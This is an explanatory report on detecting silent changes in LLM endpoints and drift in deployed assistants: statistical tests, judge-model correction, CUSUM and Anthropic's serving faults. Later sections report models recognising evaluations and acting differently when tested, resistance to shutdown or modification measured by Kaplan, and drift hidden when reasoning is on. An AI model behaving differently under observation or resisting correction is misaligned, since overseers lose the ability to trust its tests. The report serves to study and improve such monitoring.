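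*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. It found that one seller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. Passing the test does not prove that a seller provides the model it advertises, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

### How small a change the tests detect

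Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing how well such methods detect small changes. From each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, they produced 58 altered versions. Some were fine-tuned on between 1 and 512 conversations, and others had part of their weights deleted or random noise added. They tested log-probability tracking, Model Equality Testing and a simple quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, in which they checked for changes in accuracy on each question.

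The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen altered model as more different from the original than the original is from itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

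The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the quiz (0.802 to 0.944) overlap heavily, so the clear advantage of log-probability tracking over the quiz is its lower cost. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one reply per prompt per hour, so a test with ten new replies has to combine ten hours of samples.

Log-probability tracking is also more sensitive to the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing needed about half of them to be deleted. This is consistent with the 77.4% power in Gao and colleagues' simulations, because many TinyChange alterations are much subtler than compressing or watermarking a model. All three methods had difficulty detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights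 about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 live endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They could not know when a model had really changed, so they used a much stricter rule than a p-value threshold. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, which means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of 2.7 or more.

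They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them to open-weight models. These counts exaggerate the contrast with closed models because most of the endpoints served open-weight ones, but a difference remains after allowing for that. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 0.3 changes per endpoint per year (three in 11.3 endpoint-years of observation), while those of the other seven companies had 1.1 (34 in 31.5). People who choose an open model for its stability therefore get it only if they run the weights themselves.

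These changes are still only suspected, because no provider confirmed one. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four companies about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. One of them, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 129 different system fingerprints when Ristea and Mavroudis tested it a few months later. The two test periods do not overlap, but the results are consistent if most of the fingerprints reflect differences among servers that barely affect the answers.

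Providers can make this kind of monitoring harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests on OpenRouter, but not on OpenAI's own API.

### When log probabilities are hidden

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts for which the model's two top-scoring tokens are almost tied.

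If the scores of two leading tokens differ by δ, the model picks the higher one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose a tiny update moves δ from 0 to 0.01. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough. If one token starts well ahead, the model picks it every time at low temperature, both before and after the update, so the tester can't detect the change from the replies.

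Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and the noise from batches make near-ties common. To find them, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that received more than one answer, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then sends each of the five three times at every later check.

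A practical test measures how far the tokens' shares have moved between the old and new replies to each prompt, then averages over the five prompts. The simplest rule would raise an alarm if a token appeared in only the old or only the new replies. On a single prompt, this would often raise false alarms, because when two tokens are equally likely, three new replies are all the same a quarter of the time (2 × (½)³).

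On TinyChange, this time with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, in its best configuration, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Both costs assume a full set of new replies every hour. On the same basis, log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year rather than $0.14.

Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 102 of 131 live endpoints, all of them cheap. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI, the host, recorded one of these in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The method fails on endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. After a change, the tester may have to search for new border inputs.

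### False alarms from repeated testing

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. At the 1% significance level, it would raise about 88 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes, or about one every four days. A deployer watching ten endpoints would get more than two a day and would soon stop reading them. Several rules reduce the number of false alarms.

| Rule | Expected false alarms per endpoint per year |
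| --- | --- |
| Hourly test at 1% | 88 |
| Daily test at 1% | 3.7 |
| Hourly test at 1%, with an alarm only if a fresh sample also fails at 1% | 0.9 |
| Hourly test at 1% divided by 8,760 | 0.01 |

With daily testing, a change can go unnoticed for a day, which most deployers could accept. Retesting with a fresh sample is cheap, but the figure of 0.9 holds only if the two tests are independent. They are not fully independent if both use the same baseline, because an unrepresentative baseline will make every later sample look different. A large baseline reduces this problem.

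The Bonferroni correction, which Gao and colleagues used when they tested an endpoint on three sets of prompts, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Over a year of hourly tests, it lowers the level to about one in 900,000. A permutation test with ten replies on each side can't produce a p-value that small, because its minimum is 2/184,756, or about one in 92,000. The tester would need at least 12 replies on each side and more than a million shuffles, and would miss many small changes.

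*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stability Monitor that accumulates evidence over time. It sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, computes a permutation p-value against the baseline and combines successive results using e-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. If nothing changes, the product of successive e-values has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts.

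One standard conversion turns a p-value p into the e-value 1/(2√p), so p = 0.01 becomes 5. Three such results in a row multiply to 125 and trigger an alarm. If 0.01 is followed by unremarkable p-values of 0.5 and 0.8, the product falls from 5 to about 2. The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid whatever the earlier results were, and a shared baseline weakens this guarantee too.

In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model, a new version, different server software and compression at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

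None of these rules helps with an endpoint that really does keep changing. In November 2025, nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. *KBF* (2026) leaves history-based methods out of its comparison because relay services, which pass requests on to other companies' models, change too often to provide a stable baseline.

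### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that P and Q differ, but the difference can be harmless, so checking whether the quality of answers has fallen requires a separate measurement. One of the 37 changes in the field study was on an endpoint of the host Chutes, where the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Gao and colleagues found that their distance between endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart because they were wrong in different ways.

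The cause is equally uncertain. The developer may have updated the model, the host may have compressed it, or a gateway may have started sending requests to another host. For an open model, Leshin and colleagues narrow down the cause by comparing each host with all the others. If only one host has changed, the cause probably lies there. A deployer using a closed model from a single provider can't make this comparison and has to ask the provider.

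Monitoring can also miss real changes. Tests that read only the first token would miss a change that merely shortens answers, and infrequent tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's servers began misrouting Sonnet 4 requests, the fault affected 0.8% of them, so a monitor sending one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days, or never if its requests kept going to unaffected servers. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest running models on secure hardware that signs each response together with a record of the exact configuration, but this requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that does not yet exist at commercial scale.

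### What providers promise

Whether a change breaks a promise depends on which model name the deployer calls. Alarms are normal for a name such as gpt-5-chat-latest, because the model behind it is expected to change. For dated versions, OpenAI's API reference, under *Backward compatibility*, says that behaviour can differ from one version to the next and recommends fixing the version and running your own evaluations. In *Model comparison pages*, a user of OpenAI's forum quotes a stronger promise, that fixed versions exist "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". The user calls this untrue and alleges nearly two years of hidden changes. The field study found no sign of this at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, though its strict rule would have caught only large changes. A provider may also change the servers while keeping the weights fixed, and an alarm doesn't show which of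 them changed.

Promises about retiring models are more specific. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model from its API and at least three months for specialised variants, such as the chat versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models through Azure, stated in April 2026 that generally available versions stay up for at least 12 months, plus another six for existing customers. OpenRouter promises stability only for its own interface, and the providers behind it add and remove models independently.

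OpenAI appears to have recently given less notice than its own six-month minimum for general-purpose models. In November 2026, it listed the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on 14 January 2027, with a notice date of 14 October 2026, only three months earlier. The exception for safety or compliance might explain the shorter notice, but OpenAI gave no reason in the listing. The original GPT-5 got the full six months.

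These periods apply only to the API. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, and left the API unchanged. A company whose staff work in the ChatGPT app therefore had about two weeks to prepare, while one that had built the same model into its own software could keep using it.

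## Measuring shifts in use and in the quality of answers

The tests described so far send fixed prompts to the endpoint, so they do not show what customers are asking or whether the answers help them. A deployer needs its own logs to find that out. Questions are easier to measure than answers because counting them does not require anyone to decide what is correct.

### Shifts in what customers ask

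Suppose software sorts the insurer's conversations into three topics. In the baseline month, 50% were general policy questions, 30% concerned the status of a claim and 20% concerned water damage. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI), a measure used in credit scoring, combines the changes into one number:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a topic's share at baseline and qᵢ its share now.

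| Topic | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Claim status | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Water damage | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and one above 0.2 a significant change. Credit scorers often use 0.25 instead of 0.2. By this rule the insurer's mix of questions is stable, although the share about water damage has grown from 20% to 30%. The assistant gets 6% of those questions wrong and 1% of the others, so its overall error rate rises from 2% to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. At a million conversations a month, the increase adds 5,000 wrong answers each month.

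*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports du Pisanie and Visagie's criticism that the rule also ignores sample size. Even when nothing has changed, two random samples of n and m conversations differ a little. With three topics, chance alone produces a PSI above roughly 6 × (1/n + 1/m) in 5% of comparisons. For two samples of 50 conversations this limit is 0.24, so a PSI of 0.063 would be no evidence of a shift. For two samples of 1,000 the limit is 0.012, and that value is strong evidence of one. With a million conversations in each month, almost any difference exceeds the limit, and the insurer has to decide which differences matter. Multiplying each topic's change in share by its error rate, as above, is a better guide to that than the PSI.

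The PSI can also change, or fail to change, because of how the software sorts conversations. A new kind of question ends up in an old topic or under "other", and a topic that was empty at baseline makes the formula divide by zero. If the insurer replaces the sorting software, the PSI may jump even though customers are asking the same things.

### Where evidence about answers comes from

User feedback is easy to collect and is sometimes the first sign of a problem, but it comes only from people who realise that something is wrong. The customer whose pipe leaked slowly got a clear, welcome and incorrect answer, and had no reason to complain until the insurer refused the claim. Complaints also vary from week to week, and Anthropic found the first reports of trouble in August 2025 hard to tell from normal variation.

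A fixed test set avoids both problems, because the questions stay the same and someone has written down the right answers. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend grouping the questions by what would go wrong if the system failed them, and setting a minimum for each group. For an assistant that writes code, they suggest a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting every time and no security violations. An update that misses any of these minimums has to go to review, whatever its average score. They tried the idea on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and authentication tasks kept working across versions, while tasks that required structured output often broke.

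In the same trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day, which Chishti and colleagues take as a hint that the provider had changed something without announcing it. Their evidence is thin, because some prompts passed in one run and failed in another anyway, and a handful of runs is too few to distinguish a change on the server from ordinary randomness.

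A test set also becomes outdated, because it contains only the questions its writers thought of and won't cover, for example, a new exclusion in next year's contract. Only a random sample of real conversations shows how well the assistant answers the questions customers ask now, but those conversations have no answer key, so someone has to grade them.

Specialists are the natural choice for grading conversations, though they are slow and don't always agree. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed conversations with an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. In their largest batch, the first round of review raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round, meant to refute them, confirmed 85. At three minutes per conversation, grading a thousand takes 50 hours, which is the main reason companies use judge models.

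### How many conversations to grade

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its error rate has risen from 2% to 3%. It draws a random sample of n conversations from each of two months and compares the shares of wrong answers. The number it needs in each month is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03,

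n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

Reading 3,800 conversations a month at three minutes each takes 190 hours of a specialist's time. A team that reads 200 a month will usually miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, because the expected number of errors in its sample increases only from four to six.

The size of the change matters most, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a jump from 2% to 4.8%, like the one on the insurer's bad Tuesday, takes about 650 conversations. A long baseline also reduces the number of new conversations needed. If the insurer has already graded tens of thousands of earlier ones, it knows the 2% rate almost exactly and can detect a rise to 3% with about 1,750 new ones.

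Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure takes many replies, even when the failure becomes much more common. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model. Replies to the same question are not independent, so a study that asks eight questions hundreds of times each still has only eight independent pieces of evidence about how the model behaves in general.

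### Correcting a judge model's count

A judge model can grade 3,800 conversations in minutes, but its mistakes change the result. Suppose the insurer tries a cheap judge, which flags 8% of conversations as wrong. On a set that specialists have already graded, this judge flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its specificity). If θ is the true error rate, the share that the judge flags is

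p = 0.80 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

Of 1,000 conversations, 40 are wrong, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 correct ones, so most of its 80 flags are mistaken, and the reported error rate of 8% is twice the true rate of 4%. Epidemiologists correct for such errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models.

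The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity. The same 8% flag rate corresponds to an error rate of 1.4% if the true specificity is 0.93, and 6.5% if it is 0.97. A check on 100 correct answers cannot distinguish these cases, because its standard error is about two percentage points. The insurer's judge for its daily sample flagged only 20 in 1,000 answers at baseline, so its specificity must be at least about 0.98. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 50 in 1,000 even if every answer were right.

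Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the denominator of the correction formula, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, to decide whether to trust a corrected estimate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As J shrinks, the correction magnifies every error in the calibration. J also varies with the model being graded. On biology questions from a standard exam, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those by Gemma 3. Applying one calibration to both models in that subject produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

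This applies directly to monitoring, where the two models are the versions before and after an update. If the new version writes longer or more polished answers, the judge may miss more of its errors, and the insurer will record an improvement. Recalibrating after each known change guards against this but requires more human grading.

A different correction, PPI++, did better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the error rate in the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose specialists find errors in 5% of 500 conversations, and the judge flags 9% of those 500 but 8% of all conversations. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method lowers the 5% by some fraction of the one-point gap. That fraction is smaller when the judge agrees less closely with the specialists, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

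An imperfect judge also makes real changes look smaller. With J = 0.75, a rise in the true error rate from 2% to 3% appears as a rise from 6.5% to 7.25%. Detecting that takes about 18,000 conversations a month, instead of 3,800 with a perfect judge, because the judge's false flags add noise. Judges are cheap enough for a large deployer to run on that many conversations, but a small deployer may not have that many.

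### Defects that never reach the dashboard

The Rogan–Gladen formula fails if the monitoring system reports no errors. In a case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a judge model scored an ordering assistant's conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and a gate was supposed to fail the bad ones. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In an overlapping batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

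The judge had recorded many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described the assistant mishandling a confirmation or losing track of the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice because it had no category for such faults. Even correctly filed notes could not have affected the gate, because the company had built it to fail only when the assistant crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The title's "one in five" therefore reflects poor connections between the judge, its categories and the gate more than a limit of judge models. A script that sampled scenarios generated the conversations, so the counts don't show how often real customers met these defects.

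Some of the misses would be difficult for any judge that scores one reply at a time. One scripted user asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the assistant to confirm anyway. Whether the final reply was acceptable depended on what was already in the cart, but the judge recorded a problem of tone. The insurer would face the same difficulty with a customer who says early on that the house is rented out and asks about a leak five messages later. The insurer's judge needs to see the whole conversation and have a category for each kind of failure that matters, and every category must be able to trigger an alert.

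### Small rises that persist

The insurer's alert goes off when the judge finds 35 or more errors in a day's sample of 1,000. This catches a sudden jump to 48 but usually misses an increase to 30. Comparing two large samples at the end of the month would detect the smaller increase, but only after weeks of wrong answers.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the same daily counts but remembers earlier days. It comes from the statistician E. S. Page, who published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Let xₜ be the number of errors found on day t. The insurer keeps a running score S, which starts at zero:

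Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when the score S reaches a limit h. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count worth detecting. Here it is 25, halfway between 20 and 30. On a normal day the count is below 25, so the score falls towards zero. Once the error rate has risen to 3%, the score climbs by about five a day on average.

Suppose h = 12 and five consecutive days bring 22, 27, 31, 26 and 33 errors. The score goes 0, 2, 8, 9, 17, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day, although no single day reached 35 errors. The next table compares the two rules on the assumption that the conversations are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

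| True error rate | Average wait for an alarm, 35 in one day | Average wait for an alarm, CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (no change) | about 750 days | about 850 days |
| 2.5% | 31 days | 12 days |
| 3% | 5 days | 3 days |
| 4.8% | 1 day | 1 day |

The first row gives the time between false alarms, which is slightly longer for the CUSUM. Lowering h to 6 would cut the wait for an alarm at an error rate of 3% to about two days, but the insurer would get a false alarm roughly every two months. Any setting of h that shortens the wait also produces more false alarms. A deployer whose errors could injure someone should accept more false alarms than one whose assistant recommends films.

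Xie's general version of such rules raises an alarm the first time a statistic computed from all scores so far exceeds a limit. The score can be anything the deployer can record for each conversation, including human corrections, refusals or errors within one group of customers. Xie also warns that in a deployed system each score may depend on earlier ones. For example, water damage claims arrive in clusters after a storm, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table indicates. After an alarm, the deployer may need a new baseline.

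### Studying conversations without reading them

All of these methods require a person or a model to examine the conversations, which privacy rules often limit at a provider. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn how people use its models without showing analysts individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio drops groups with too few people and shows the analyst the titles and sizes of the rest. A provider could use these sizes to calculate a stability index each month, and the method can also find topics that nobody had thought to list.

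Aggregation loses detail that monitoring often needs. Rao and colleagues quote the developers of Clio on a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The developers also caution that patterns found in one company's traffic may not apply to other systems, whose users and abilities differ. At the insurer, such a tool might report a growing group of questions about leaking pipes. It would not reveal that the answers came from last year's wording, because nothing in the conversation looks wrong. Staff also could not identify the customers who needed a letter. Minimum group sizes also hide a new fault while it affects few people. One partial remedy is to have a judge model grade each conversation before the software discards the text, and to publish each group's error count alongside its size.

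### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Fixed questions and a judge model can also measure whether a model's conduct has changed, such as by becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests. In October 2026, Kaplan proposed testing such a measurement the way a laboratory tests a scale. A technician weighs the same object twice, then weighs objects of known weight, and states the smallest difference the scale can show.

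The instrument's questions test whether a model turns down power and resources it doesn't need, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two dispositions have 30 questions each, in six wordings. Another model classifies the replies. Every comparison is paired, so both versions answer the same questions and Kaplan compares their answers question by question. Some questions draw worse answers from any model, and pairing keeps this from adding noise.

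For the null test, each model version answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero. On the questions about power and resources, the measured difference was typically about three percentage points, and its 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. A deployer can run the same check by splitting one day's conversations at random and comparing the halves.

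Kaplan then produced drift of known strength by further training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, a chosen share of which gave subtly harmful advice. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. The table shows how many percentage points less often Qwen turned down unneeded power and resources after training that included harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone.

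| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model whose training was 75% harmful seemed unaffected. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers 30 points worse. Readings of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the share of harmful training rose. At 75%, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, were enough to hide most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, seemed to hide some of it too, though Kaplan is less sure of this.

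The model was apparently not concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer made up under 2% of replies. Kaplan offers two more likely explanations. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Reasoning may also give the developer's original safety training a chance to take effect. Training on harmful examples that include reasoning would help decide between these explanations, but nobody has yet reported that experiment on these models.

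The results of a test run with reasoning on apply only to that setting. Companies often shorten reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. A model that passed its tests before such a change may behave differently afterwards. Kaplan tested only two small models, so it is unknown whether drift is as well hidden in larger ones. All of the drift in those tests was also caused deliberately.

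The instrument also limits what a finding of "no change" can show. With reasoning on, the version with the 75% dose was within three percentage points of its reference, so a larger drift in that setting is unlikely. For Llama after training on correct advice, Kaplan could not exclude a drift of five points, so the result means only that the test found no change. Reports of passed tests don't usually give the size of drift that could have been missed. Averages can also hide a change in a single disposition. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the overall score of the fully harmful version fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while one of the seven fell by about 18.

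Kaplan concludes that asking more questions improves precision more than a better judge would. This is reasonable for Kaplan's classifier, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it regraded a reply. It doesn't hold for the insurer's errors, which are so rare that a judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct answers flags more correct answers than incorrect ones. In that case, a better judge would reduce the number of conversations needed by thousands.

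### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new findings on 2 December 2026. In 96% of the episodes of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected.

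A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to capturing when the model acts on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction, and that readers can't correct the test results without that estimate.

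Kaplan's data are somewhat reassuring about unintended drift. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. In the condition where Qwen mentioned tests most often, in 75% of its reasoning, its behaviour had not changed. These results don't apply to a model that hides drift on purpose, which would defeat any set of questions it could recognise.

How much a model's ability to recognise tests limits monitoring depends on what the deployer measures. A question about burst pipes looks the same whether a customer or a tester sends it, and a random sample of real conversations contains no tests to recognise. Questions about whether a model would resist shutdown are much easier to recognise as tests, and few customers ask them. Basing these test questions on real conversations makes them harder to recognise. Readings of the model's internal activity may also help,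 but only those with access to the weights can take them.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults in 2025 shows how these methods perform during a real decline in quality. None of the faults involved a new model.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Known reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouting | 5 August | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) |
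| Corrupted output | 25 August | Servers gave a high probability to tokens that should be rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share given |
| Lost tokens | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 suspected; no share given |

The misrouting affected 0.8% of requests but a much larger share of users, because each person sends many requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached the same model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

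The third fault had the longest history. Anthropic spreads each model over many chips, which have to agree on the most probable next token. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the chips sometimes disagreed and the most probable token was dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024, then replaced it on 26 August 2025 with what they believed was a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed a second problem, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so repeating a user's failed prompt was not a reliable test. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact but slightly slower method.

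The company had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups of users first. It says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Because of noise, the fault would have been very hard to detect in its first weeks from an average over all traffic. Suppose that 2% of answers are normally bad and that going to the wrong server adds 20 percentage points to that rate. (Anthropic has not published the real figure.) If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.16%, and detecting the rise takes about 125,000 graded answers from each period. If 16% do, the overall rate rises to 5.2%, and about 530 answers from each period are enough.

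Sorting the answers by server would have made the problem much easier to detect. Under the same assumptions, the affected servers would have had a 22% error rate against 2% elsewhere, and about 40 graded answers from each group would usually have been enough to show the difference. A deployer can't see which server handled a request, but it can compare error rates across its own customers, regions or document versions. If a group stands out, the deployer should check the result on a fresh sample, as with repeated endpoint tests.

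Anthropic had a warning on 29 August, when complaints jumped. The traffic change that worsened the misrouting had gone out the same day, but nobody connected the two at first. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Afterwards, the company said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and had built evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also added a simple check for unexpected characters, which needs no judge model.

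### The same problem in 2026

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 shows that this did not solve the problem. The three changes each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no visible loss of quality from the instruction to keep replies short. Many staff were using builds that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug that erased the model's earlier reasoning, so engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it.

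The 3% drop that exposed the instruction could mean a fall from, say, 80% to 77% of tasks solved. Detecting a fall of that size by comparing two separate samples takes about 2,900 tasks for each version. A paired comparison takes fewer, because both versions attempt the same tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and tests the effect of removing individual lines.

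Meanwhile, an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, had measured the decline by auditing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). In these logs, the assistant had shifted from studying the code before changing it to editing straight away, and its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match closely. Laurenzo could see the shift without grading any answers, because the logs already record the order in which an agent reads and edits files. Any deployer that keeps such logs can measure the same shift every day.

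## Real-time guardrails and what they add to monitoring

Monitoring finds a fault only after some customers have received bad answers. A guardrail can act while the software is still handling the request, but its false flags are harder to tolerate because each one leaves a customer without an answer. When a judge model used for monitoring raises false flags, the insurer can correct the monthly error rate to account for them.

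### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells the insurer's assistant that a pipe has burst, asks whether the policy covers the damage, and wants the payout sent to a new bank account.

1. An input filter checks the message before it reaches the model. Simple rules take almost no time. Filters that are themselves small language models take longer: the three in *RealGuard* (2026), with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, need 27, 49 and 57 milliseconds.
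2. The model writes its answer, usually the slowest automatic step. In *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), 95% of requests cleared a chain of four checks within 118 milliseconds, while the large models in the same study needed over four seconds to finish 95% of theirs.
3. An output filter checks the answer. If it waits for the full text, so does the customer, which is why some filters score the text token by token and can stop it midway. A stopped answer still costs money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for the input and for whatever the model wrote before the block.
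4. A permission check determines whether the assistant may use a tool. Before the software changes the bank account, ordinary code looks up whether the customer has logged in and owns the policy.
5. A fraudster could ask for the same change, so the insurer's rules send it to a member of staff. The customer may wait for hours, and at three minutes per case, 5,000 cases a month would take 250 hours of work.

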